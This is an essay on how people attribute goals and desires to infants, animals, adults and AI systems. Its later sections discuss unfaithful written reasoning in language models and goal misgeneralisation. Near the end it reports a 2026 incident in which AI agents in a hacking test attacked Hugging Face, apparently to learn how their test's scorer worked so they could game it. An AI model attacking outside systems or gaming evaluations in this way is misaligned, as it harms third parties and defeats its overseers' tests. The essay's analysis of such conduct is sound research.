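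In 1998 the psychologist Amanda Woodward showed infants a hand that repeatedly reached for one of two toys. She then swapped the toys' positions. Nine-month-olds looked longer when the hand followed its old path to the other toy than when it took a new path to the same toy. They did not respond this way when a rod rather than a hand touched the toy. The infants thus seemed to treat a person's reach, but not a rod's movement, as directed at a particular toy.

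According to the psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra, infants make sense of such events by taking a "teleological stance", in which they assume that an action is an efficient way of reaching an outcome given the physical constraints. A jump is efficient when a barrier is in the way, but an infant who assumes efficiency should expect a straight path when there is no barrier. She can also infer a likely goal from an action and its surroundings. She doesn't need to attribute a belief or a desire to the circle to do either.

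*Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998), also by Csibra and Gergely, illustrates the difference with two answers to why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" gives only a goal, while "It wanted to be on the other side" attributes a mental state. Csibra and Gergely argue that the second kind of explanation develops out of the first. In *Is Goal Ascription Possible in Minimal Mindreading?*, Butterfill and Apperly (2016) similarly distinguish a goal, which is an outcome, from a goal state, such as an intention, which gives an action its goal. They suggest how an infant could manage Woodward's task without any idea of goal states. Each time someone reached for the ball instead of the teddy, the infant would raise its estimate of how likely that person is to choose the ball again.

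Even adults who use the word "wants" may not be attributing a state of mind. Roessler and Perner (2015), in *Pro-social cognition*, observe that talk about what people want is often just talk about their goals. If Max is taking an umbrella to stay dry, it follows that he wants to stay dry, and saying so tells us nothing more about him. If the owner uses "wants" in this way, she is claiming less than Goldie took her to be claiming.

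Roessler and Perner suggest that toddlers see what would be good about the outcome of an action and how the action would bring it about, rather than seeing the action as the mere working of a mechanism. If a toddler thought of someone's reaching only as having a function, as a heart has the function of pumping blood, it would be hard to understand why she goes over to help. A surgeon who fits a pacemaker helps the heart pump blood, but he isn't doing the heart a favour. Roessler and Perner think that a child can understand reasons in terms of good outcomes before she can explain actions by beliefs and desires.

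Assuming that behaviour is efficient is useful because behaviour that produces a result often does so fairly directly. But the assumption does not help us tell what caused the efficient behaviour. On an ordinary evening, a cat that scratches from habit gets indoors as directly as one that scratches because it wants to be inside.

### Whether we perceive goals

In *Goal Ascription for the A-rational*, the philosopher Sam Clarke argues from three kinds of evidence that we identify some goals without reasoning about them, much as we recognise speech sounds.

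Some of the evidence concerns speed. In a 2013 study, three-month-olds began to stiffen their legs or raise their arms within about 100 milliseconds of a carer moving to pick them up. By one estimate, people take between 125 and 167 milliseconds to identify a speech sound, which is among the fastest mental processes. The infants therefore seem to have had no time to perceive the movement and then reason about its purpose. However, they may have been responding to some feature of the approach without identifying its goal, an objection that Clarke concedes critics could raise.

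People also can't tell how they recognise goals. A person's wrist speed and grip width differ slightly depending on whether she is picking something up to eat, throw or give away. Adults use these differences to identify what she is going to do, but seem unaware of having done so when experimenters ask them afterwards. Clarke knew about the differences and spent a good deal of time in a café trying to spot them as people picked up their mugs, but couldn't.

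Clarke's remaining evidence is that infants seem to ignore relevant things they know. Southgate, Johnson and Csibra habituated infants of six to eight months to a person who moved a box aside and then took hold of an object. They then showed them two new events. In one, the person had to move an additional box first. In the other, the person reached the object with an arm that snaked round the obstacles, which no human arm could do. The infants looked longer at the event with the extra box. Infants of this age apparently know something about how limbs move, so if they had been reasoning about the action, the impossible arm should have surprised them.

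If Clarke is right, seeing a goal may be like seeing the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which one line still looks longer than the other after we have measured them. He admits that nobody has shown this directly, and he suggests an experiment in which people know someone's goal but see wrist and grip movements that fit a different one. If the misleading movements still affected people's responses, their impression of a goal would be independent of their beliefs. An owner who knew that her cat scratched purely from habit might then still see it as trying to get in, and her impression would be no evidence that it was.

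Akshan deAlwis, a philosopher, asks why desires are so easy to attribute. Children can attribute desires that differ from their own well before they pass the usual tests of whether they understand false beliefs. Some who fail those tests can still attribute incompatible desires to two people, as when one wants a team to win and the other wants it to lose. Westra and Nagel (2021), in *Mindreading in Conversation*, had proposed an explanation of why knowledge is easier to attribute than belief. We can use our own picture of the world to keep track of what a person knows, because it is true, but we need a separate picture for her beliefs, because they may be false.

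In *Factive Mentalizing and the Attribution of Desire* (2025), deAlwis objects that this explanation should make desires hard to attribute too. People can want things that are not the case, and they want different things, so we have to keep a separate record of what each person wants. He thinks desires are easy to attribute because they are obvious from what people do, whereas beliefs are harder to infer. He calls this the "efficient recovery account" in *Desire, decoupling, and factive mentalizing*, published in *Mind & Language*.

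The account gives us some reason to trust our attributions of desire, because a quick inference that was usually wrong would be of little use. But people have mostly practised this inference on other people, whose actions often come from what they want, and it may go wrong with overtrained mice.

### How much a biased witness can tell us

We can make the worry about such attributions more exact by asking how much more often people see a goal when there is one than when there isn't:

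> strength of the evidence = P(people see a goal, if there is one) ÷ P(people see a goal, if there is none)

If people are equally likely to see a goal whether or not it is there, seeing one should not change anybody's mind. In Heider and Simmel's first group, 33 of 34 women (97 per cent) described the cardboard figures as living things that were doing something. Suppose people see goals just as readily in animals that have none, and never miss a goal that is there. An owner would then be only 1 ÷ 0.97, or about 1.03, times as likely to think her cat wants to come in when it does as when it doesn't, so her impression would be almost worthless as evidence.

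But 97 per cent is surely too high for everyday life. Heider and Simmel filmed a fight, a chase and an escape, whereas people who watch a leaf blow across a lawn seldom think it is fleeing. An owner has also had years to notice when she was wrong about her cat. Her impression is probably better evidence than the calculation suggests, though we can't say how much better unless we test her when we know what the cat wants.

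The calculation also doesn't support the view that the cat has no goal. If people would see a goal whether or not there was one, then their seeing one is little evidence either way. Viewers of a film about a real quarrel would correctly describe it in much the same terms that Heider and Simmel's students used for the triangles.

We therefore need evidence that doesn't depend on how the behaviour looks to us. Adams and Dickinson had such evidence because they counted lever presses rather than relying on anyone's impression of whether their rats seemed to want the food.

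### The dispute over anthropomorphism

Anthropomorphism means attributing human psychological qualities to animals, and the word usually implies that doing so is a mistake. The word originally referred to the error of giving God or the angels human form. According to *What are Animals?* (Wynne, 2007), George Henry Lewes first applied it to animals in 1858, when he warned against speaking of the "vision" of molluscs that could barely detect light.

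Clive Wynne, a psychologist who studies animal behaviour, opposes all anthropomorphism, even the cautious kind recommended by researchers such as Gordon Burghardt, who think that imagining oneself in an animal's place can suggest hypotheses to test. Wynne says that everyday psychological words explain nothing when we apply them to animals. He calls this the nominalist fallacy, the belief that we have explained something by naming it. People make the same mistake when they say that opium causes sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which just means a power to cause sleep.

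Wynne's example is a dog that cowers when its owner comes home and finds something broken. The owner says the dog feels remorse. Wynne has noticed that puppies don't cower in front of broken things until someone has scolded them over one, and that a sensitive dog may cower over damage its owner knows it didn't do. He suggests that the dog has simply learned to associate broken objects with scolding. This explanation predicts, for example, that other well-known effects of associative learning should appear under the right conditions.

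Wynne is probably right about the dog, but his own evidence undermines his claim that remorse can't be tested. If the dog cowered because it regretted what it had done, it should not cower over damage done by someone else. Wynne observed that it sometimes does, which counts against the owner's explanation. That explanation may be false, but it isn't empty, because evidence can count against it.

Wynne also objects that such explanations appeal to non-material causes and to private experiences that nobody else can observe. This may be a fair criticism of some talk about animal feelings. But someone who explains a rat's behaviour by a desire can hold that the desire is a state of the rat's brain. An experimenter can change that desire and see what happens without observing the rat's private experience.

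Andrews (2011), in *Beyond Anthropomorphism*, defends attributing psychological states to animals. She accepts that people are biased towards seeing minds everywhere, but notes that they are also prone to the gambler's fallacy and to preferring the first explanation they hear. If a bias made scientific study of a subject impossible, we would have to give up science altogether. She thinks we should design our methods to counter the bias rather than assume that animals have no psychological states, since that assumption could also be mistaken.

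Andrews notes that psychologists attribute interests, beliefs and desires to infants who can't yet speak, with little worry about "adultomorphism". She proposes holding animals to the same standard of evidence. An attribution is warranted if it takes account of what is normal for the species and its culture, has predictive power, and matches how we attribute a similar property to these infants.

The first of these conditions requires familiarity with the animals. Andrews describes a young orangutan called Jovan who would suck his thumb to disarm the person working with him, then grab a pen or a backpack and run off. A visitor would misread the thumb-sucking, but his carers had learned to hold on to their belongings. Familiarity can also keep us from underestimating animals. In early experiments, gorillas seemed unable to recognise themselves in mirrors. Researchers who knew gorillas well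 pointed out that gorillas avert their eyes from strangers, and strangers had been standing near the mirror. When later researchers allowed for this, gorillas did recognise themselves.

She adds that research on infants relies on the same sort of knowledge. Experimenters treat an infant's looking as a sign of interest because people who spend time with infants have learned that it usually is. The studies by Gergely and Woodward, which show how readily infants see goals, therefore depend on adults' judgements about what is going on in infants.

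The comparison with infants is a good argument for holding animals and infants to the same standard, but it doesn't show that the standard for infants is high enough. Andrews reports that developmental psychologists generally accept that children have beliefs and desires by the age of one. Yet the one-year-olds in Kenward's button experiment did not pass, so the experimental evidence that rats act on desires is better than the evidence about children of that age. It would be reasonable to ask for the same kind of evidence about animals and infants.

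Waldberg (2023), in *Can We Understand Nonhuman Minds Without Folk Psychology?*, describes an argument by the psychologist Sara Shettleworth that, before we look at the evidence, everyday ("folk") psychological explanations of an animal's behaviour are less likely to be true than their rivals. Andrews has since written that research on animals should start with folk psychology but not end with it. Waldberg thinks both sides may be right, because folk psychology could be necessary to the science and still damage it.

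### When adults explain themselves

Wynne and Andrews disagree about how to study creatures that can't tell us why they act. Human adults can explain their actions, but experiments have shown that their explanations are often wrong.

"Telling More Than We Can Know", a 1977 review by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes one of their own studies, in which shoppers were asked to pick the best of four pairs of nylon stockings that were in fact identical. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked for their reasons, none of them mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it could have affected them. The review also discusses an older experiment, in which people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to hold at once. When the experimenter brushed against one cord and set it swinging,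 many soon thought of swinging a cord themselves. Most did not mention this hint when they explained how they had found the solution, including a psychology professor who said he had pictured monkeys swinging through trees.

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. On some trials they then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. In three of the fifteen trials, they used a conjuring trick to hand over the face that the person had rejected. People noticed the swap at once in only about 13 per cent of these trials, and in no more than 26 per cent even when the count included people who later said they had noticed. In the other trials, people explained a choice they had not made. One man said that he liked earrings, although the woman he had chosen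 wasn't wearing any. Johansson and colleagues called this "choice blindness".

His liking for earrings can't have been why he chose a woman without them. He was making his own behaviour look sensible afterwards, as the cat's owner may do with her cat's behaviour. He was sincere, and his explanation would have satisfied anyone who hadn't seen the trick.

These experiments weaken the argument that adults' desires are real causes because adults can report them. Hutto's advice to ask people why they acted is still good, since often nobody is better placed to answer, but their answer is only one more piece of evidence. Andrews suggests that animals and infants may be easier to study than adults in one respect, because they can't mislead us with words.

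But the experiments don't show that adults' desires are honorific too. The man gave the wrong explanation for choosing a face, but he may well have chosen it because he found it more attractive. The shoppers picked a pair of stockings because Nisbett and Wilson had asked them to find the best one, and they didn't notice what made them choose one identical pair over another. If people are wrong about which desire moved them, something else did, and it may have been another desire, as with Davidson's poisoner. We also have evidence about adults' desires that doesn't depend on what they say, such as the soft drinks experiment.

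A defender of Goldie could still say that adults differ from cats because adults usually act for reasons, even if they sometimes misreport them. The philosopher Emma Borg defends the claim that adults usually act for reasons in *Acting for Reasons* (2024). She repeats it in *We Are Reasons-Responsive Creatures*, an interview with Mölder (2025), and adds that perhaps infants and some animals act for reasons too. Her opponents cite experiments to argue that people rely on biases and mental shortcuts instead.

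Borg borrows an example from Fodor to show how well explanations by reasons work. Someone phones to ask her to give a lecture, she says she will be on the three o'clock flight next Thursday, and on Thursday they both turn up at the airport. If one of them isn't there, the cause is more likely to be the airline or the traffic than a mistake in their predictions about each other. Their success is impressive, but the cat's neighbour also predicts well without attributing any desires.

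Her reply about shortcuts is more useful here. A shortcut might be a habit that ignores reasons, or it might be a rule of thumb that takes account of only some of the evidence. Using such a rule can be rational when looking further would take too long. People who rely on one are still responding to reasons, although they may not be able to say which ones.

To find out which kind of shortcut Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers were using, we could put a torn pair of stockings on the far right. If they still chose that pair, they would be acting from something like a habit. If they chose another, position had only broken a tie, and their wish for good stockings was still guiding their choice. A cat that scratches only when it hears footsteps in the kitchen is also using very little of the available evidence. By Borg's standard, it could still be acting for a reason, but we would have to check that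 it stops scratching when it no longer wants to come in.

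## Goals in machines and other non-human systems

The shoppers who explained their choice of stockings gave their reasons after choosing, whereas some computer programs appear to give their reasons first. A language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue a passage piece by piece, and developers often have it write out its reasoning before it answers or acts. People readily say that such a program wants to finish its task.

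If a desire produces behaviour only through practical reasoning, these programs seem stronger candidates for having desires than rats, because they write out their reasoning. But if the test is whether the value of an outcome controls what a system does, as in outcome devaluation, the written reasoning may be irrelevant, since a program could write excellent reasoning that had no effect on its actions.

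### Whether written reasoning produces the answer

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested the effect of written reasoning by putting mistakes into it. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three written steps and altered one step, for instance by changing a 2 to a 7 or by adding a confident claim that a wrong option was right. Then they deleted everything after that step and made the model continue.

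Jia and Mu collected 21,238 continuations from Gemma-2-9B, a small model made by Google. The model followed the mistake to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of cases on school mathematics problems, 22.3 per cent on multiple-choice questions about many subjects, and 40.9 per cent on a set of harder reasoning puzzles. These tasks differed in the kind of mistake as well as in difficulty, because the mathematics problems had altered numbers or operations and the rest had misleading sentences. Jia and Mu then tried both kinds of mistake on easy and hard tasks, and found that the task's difficulty for the model mattered far more than the kind of mistake. Misleading sentences led to wrong answers in 6.5 per cent of cases on the school problems, while altered numbers did so in 64.5 per cent of cases on harder arithmetic.

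Gemma's reasoning may have helped on the easy problems. A woman who finds a 7 in her working where the question has a 2 will ignore the 7 and get the right answer, but her working may still have helped her. Jia and Mu claim only to have measured how tightly the written steps constrain what comes next. They leave open whether those steps match the computation inside the model.

Other researchers have looked inside models for answers that were settled in advance, using probes, which are simple statistical classifiers trained to read some fact from a network's activity. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On easy recall questions, they could read the final answer from the internal activity long before the written reasoning revealed it. On difficult science questions, they found what they call genuine reasoning.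 Changes of direction in the text, such as "aha" moments, occurred almost only in responses where the probe also registered a large shift. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that an early answer can also cause the final one. Pushing a model's activity in the direction the probe had found shifted the answer far more than an equally large push in an unrelated direction.

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied a choice of action rather than an answer. They gave two small reasoning models requests, each with a list of software tools, and recorded whether the model used a tool. A probe of the model's internal activity predicted the choice before the model had written any reasoning, with a score above 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then calculated the average difference in internal activity between cases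 where a model used a tool and cases where it didn't, and added or subtracted that difference while the model was running. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11 and 79 per cent of the choices, depending on the model and the test. A similar change derived from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none.

The written reasoning often made the reversed choice look sensible. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the model's only tool was a volume control. The model normally wrote that it couldn't play music. When the researchers pushed it toward the opposite choice, it wrote that the user wanted the song and the available function set the volume, so the correct action was to set the volume to 100. This resembles the case of the man who said he liked earrings to explain a choice he had not made, except that the model gave its explanation before acting.

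A defender of Goldie might want to credit language models with desires because they reason in writing, but would therefore have to check, for each kind of task, whether the reasoning produced the action. On hard tasks, it often seems to. But none of these experiments shows that a model has a desire. Esakkiraja and colleagues changed an inclination to use a tool but did not test whether that inclination depended on what the tool would bring about. Testing that would require changing the value of the result while keeping everything else the same.

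### Systems that would adapt if their actions had different effects

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions influenced the world in a different way. This definition does not mention reasoning. A firm that sets its prices to make a profit would set different prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider, so the rock is not an agent.

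Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it heads for only three times in four, and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. From these figures we can work out what the mouse should do:

> chance of cheese if it heads right = (0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.70
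>
> chance of cheese if it heads left = (0.75 × 0.1) + (0.25 × 0.9) = 0.30

Suppose there is cheese to the right of a mouse on ice, and the mouse slips to the wrong side one time in four. If it is after the cheese, it should head right. If we then make the ice worse, so that it slips to the wrong side three times in four, it should head left in order to end up on the right. The mouse can't adapt to a change it doesn't know about, so we have to leave the new ice in place for many trials and see which way it settles on heading. If it switches to heading left, it passes the test. If it never switches, it is like Hershberger's chicks, which kept running after a food cup that their running drove away.

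Kenton and colleagues apply the definition to a thermostat. Suppose someone alters the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still switch the heater on whenever the room is cold, so it does not count as an agent. Bennett also denied that his thermostat wanted warmth, but his reason was that a simple rule about temperatures already covers all its behaviour. Kenton and colleagues do count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, because the designers would have built the thermostat differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room.

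They apply the same definition to trained policies. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, and a training procedure makes the rewarded ones more likely. After training, the policy is normally fixed. If we then reversed the controls of the video game it had learned, it would generally keep pressing the old buttons, although training with the reversed controls would have produced a different policy. So the training process is an agent by this definition, but the finished policy generally isn't, just as a cat that scratches at the door purely from habit isn't.

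Language models may be an exception. Their developers usually stop changing them after training too, but a model can read in its instructions that something has changed. If we tell it that the button marked "save" now deletes the file, and it stops pressing that button, it has adapted without retraining. We would have to test it with changes quite unlike those in its training text, because otherwise it might only be repeating a response it learned for that situation.

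### How well a goal predicts behaviour

Kenton and colleagues' definition sorts systems into agents and non-agents. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes a measure of how goal-directed a system is. The measure is based on Dennett's idea that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does.

In their simplest example, a mouse finds cheese on its left or its right equally often, and goes towards the cheese eight times in ten. To calculate its score, we follow three steps:

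1. Assume that the mouse is after the cheese, and work out how it would behave at every level of competence, while assuming as little else about it as possible.
2. Choose the level that best predicts what the mouse actually did. Here it is the level at which the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time.
3. Compare this prediction with a random guess, using the logarithm of the probability that each gave to the mouse's actual choices.

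> score = (0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, as does any system whose choices can't affect the outcome. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues explain that the score measures how unlikely it is that the mouse's record with the cheese is an accident.

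The score depends on which goal we test for. A mouse that always goes left, wherever the cheese is, scores 0 for the goal of getting cheese and 0.69 for the goal of being on the left. When nobody knows what a system's goal might be, MacDermott and colleagues search a class of possible goals for the one that best predicts its behaviour. The wider the class, the easier it is to find a goal that fits, which was Bennett's worry about the animal that screams at an eagle.

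This measure can't distinguish a desire from a habit. While pellets keep coming, a rat that presses a lever out of habit may behave as predictably as a rat that wants pellets, and would then get the same score. A thermostat that switches the heater on exactly when the room is cold could get the maximum score for the goal of keeping the room warm, although it fails Kenton and colleagues' test. A high score shows that a goal summarises what a system does in the conditions we have observed, but the system might behave differently in other conditions.

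### The agent that ran past the coin

The conditions in which we observe a system can mislead us about its goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a program trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left end of a level, avoids obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers moved it, the program still made its way skilfully to the end of the level but generally ignored the coin. They called this goal misgeneralisation, because the program had kept its skills in the new conditions without pursuing what its designers had rewarded.

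During training, "it wants the coin" and "it wants to reach the right end" had fitted the successful runs equally well. Success rates on the new levels can also wrongly suggest that a program wants the coin. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a program trained in the standard way got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline program. The trained program seems to have picked up most of its coins because they were in its path, and it may have done slightly better than the baseline only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. More varied training helps. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a program trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to collect coins placed anywhere in the level.

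The program that ran past the coin evidently did not have the coin as its goal, but we can't conclude that its goal was to reach the end of the level. It may have learned only to keep moving right and jump over obstacles. To find out, we would need to test it on levels where the end is on the left.

The program learned to run right because that led to the coin, its only source of reward. On Millikan's account, running right may therefore have the function of reaching the coin even when the program runs past it, just as a cat's habitual scratching may have the function of getting it indoors. To predict what the program will do next, we need to find out what controls its movements now, because its reward history is a poor guide.

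### Whether language models try their best

With a language model, we can state a goal in the instructions and see how hard the model works towards it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the extent to which a system uses its abilities for a given goal:

> goal-directedness = (actual result − result of random choices) ÷ (result if it fully used its abilities − result of random choices)

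By this definition, a model with poor abilities can still score 1 if it does as well as those abilities allow. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated world of blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest tower it could out of two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but every measurement included a random error, so it was worth measuring several times. To find out how well each model could measure, they also had it estimate the height of one block in a separate task.

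Suppose random choices would give towers averaging 15 centimetres, and a model's towers would average 17 if it measured as well as it can. If its towers actually average 16, it scores (16 − 15) ÷ (17 − 15), or 0.5.

Most of the models did not fully use their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. All of them took fewer measurements when measuring was a step towards building a tower than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but continued without taking them. When the researchers told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", its towers improved but still fell well short of what it could have built. Everitt and colleagues ran these tests in March and April 2025, and later models may behave differently.

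Skipping measurements does not prove that a model's goal of building the towers was weak. Everitt and colleagues tested only the goal in the instructions, and they point out that developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model that skips measurements might be pursuing one of those goals instead, as an animal may give up on food to save energy. Persistence does not prove that a model is pursuing a goal either. Some of the weaker models got stuck repeating the same output, which looked like determination but was more like habit.

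*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a test that also changed an agent's surroundings. The agent coped with changes that left the task equally hard, but irrelevant things that looked like goals affected its behaviour. The researchers also used probes to look for information about the goal in the agent's internal activity. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that looking inside a model for anything like a desire is too fragile unless researchers ground it in behaviour. The "Baby Shark" experiment supports their argument, since a probe could detect that the model was about to use a tool without showing what, if anything, it was using the tool for.

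### A motive attributed after an attack

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was running in a test of hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack with a researcher from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by understanding how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than by stealing the answers.

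The main evidence is what the agents wrote as they worked. METR had AI models analyse the records of 100 agents that joined during the hour with the most arrivals. The models found an interest in the scorer in 97 records, an interest in solutions or in records of earlier attempts in 89, and a wish to help other agents in 21. They classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60 per cent of the agents, and solutions or earlier records as the main motive for about 30 per cent.

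The agents' circumstances also support METR's explanation. Many had impossible tasks and had written that they were very confident of this, so they had little reason to look for a proper solution. They already had a way to produce the answers that the test required, but they expected the scorer to reject any answer they had obtained improperly. OpenAI had not set up the scorer to check how answers were obtained. The agents' mistake helps to explain why they kept looking for information they didn't need, just as a woman's mistaken belief that a broken bell works explains why she rings it.

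However, METR did not have time to check the AI models' classifications in detail, and thought that the two main motives were often hard to tell apart. It relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis, although about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, and found that it often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reading. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and were just hoping to find something interesting. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, says in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that learning about the scorer was the most common reason in the agents' written reasoning, which is a more cautious claim than saying it motivated the attack.

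The agents wrote their reasons before and during the attack, so their reasons are better evidence than an explanation given afterwards. But the model that set the volume to 100 also wrote its reasons first. Requests from other agents might have influenced the agents more than their writing suggests. According to the analysis, 25 of the 100 joined at least partly because of an assignment or a division of labour, and one researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. An agent that had learned to do whatever work others proposed might have written about the scorer only because the others were writing about it.

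We could test METR's explanation in a closed simulation with no real target. We would give some agents a complete and believable description of the scorer before they had the chance to join an attack. If they joined as readily as agents without the description, learning about the scorer could not have been their main motive. The description would have to leave their tasks unfinished, since agents that have finished have no occasion to join. We could give other agents the answers but no information about the scorer, and METR's explanation predicts that they would still join. To test the effect of requests, we could have other agents propose work unrelated to the scorer.

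METR could not run such a test on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it. We also can't learn much from the end of the attack. Activity fell off after the agents had found little that would help them trick the scorer, but many of their runs ended at about the same time. METR's explanation is plausible, but nobody has yet tested it in this way.

### Whether language models have desires

Even if METR's explanation passed these tests, philosophers would disagree about whether the agents wanted anything. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, discuss interpretationism, a view like Dennett's on which a system can have beliefs and desires because of patterns in its overall behaviour. They note that interpretationists may hold that language models have beliefs and desires. The view does not require a system to be conscious, sentient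 or intelligent, and it allows even very simple creatures to have these attitudes. On this view, the agents would have a desire if the best interpretation of their behaviour attributed it to them.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein examine both the internal workings of language models and their dispositions to act. They argue that the models meet key conditions of each main kind of theory of representation, including theories like Millikan's that appeal to function. If so, it would be easier to credit models with beliefs and desires. But a street map represents a city and has no desires, so to show that a model has a desire, we would also have to show that a representation of some outcome guides what it does.

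Chatbots make it especially easy to assume that a machine has goals. In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) points out that if people gave similar replies, we would assume that they wanted to be cooperative and believed that their words were cooperative. He asks whether the same is true of the models. Our impression is poor evidence that it is, because models learn from text by people who had wants and beliefs. Their replies would therefore probably look like the work of someone with desires whether or not the models had any.

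Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a model's outputs have literal meaning only if certain kinds of intention lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have such intentions. If they are right, a model that prints "I want to finish this task" has not reported a desire or anything else. Its written reasoning would also be meaningless and could hardly count as practical reasoning, so language models would lose their apparent advantage over rats.

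But this argument does not rule out desires. A rat can press a lever because it wants a pellet, even though it doesn't intend its squeaks to have a literal meaning. A language model might likewise lack the intentions needed for meaningful speech but still have a state that represents an outcome and steers it towards that outcome. We would have to look for such a state by changing what the outcome is worth to the model, which we could do without relying on its self-reports.

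### Goals and moral interests

A goal can control a system's behaviour without being an interest that matters morally. Blocking a hungry animal's way to food may harm it because it can suffer, but it is much less clear that stopping a program from finishing a task harms the program. The tests in this section measure prediction, adaptation and effort, and a system could do well on all of them without feeling anything. A thermostat might get the highest possible score for keeping a room warm, but opening a window would not wrong it. Interpretationists can credit a system with desires without claiming that it is sentient, so they need a further argument to show that frustrating those desires is bad for it.

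A creature can also have interests it does not act on. The overtrained mice kept pressing their levers whether or not they wanted the drink, but it would still have been wrong to hurt them for no reason.
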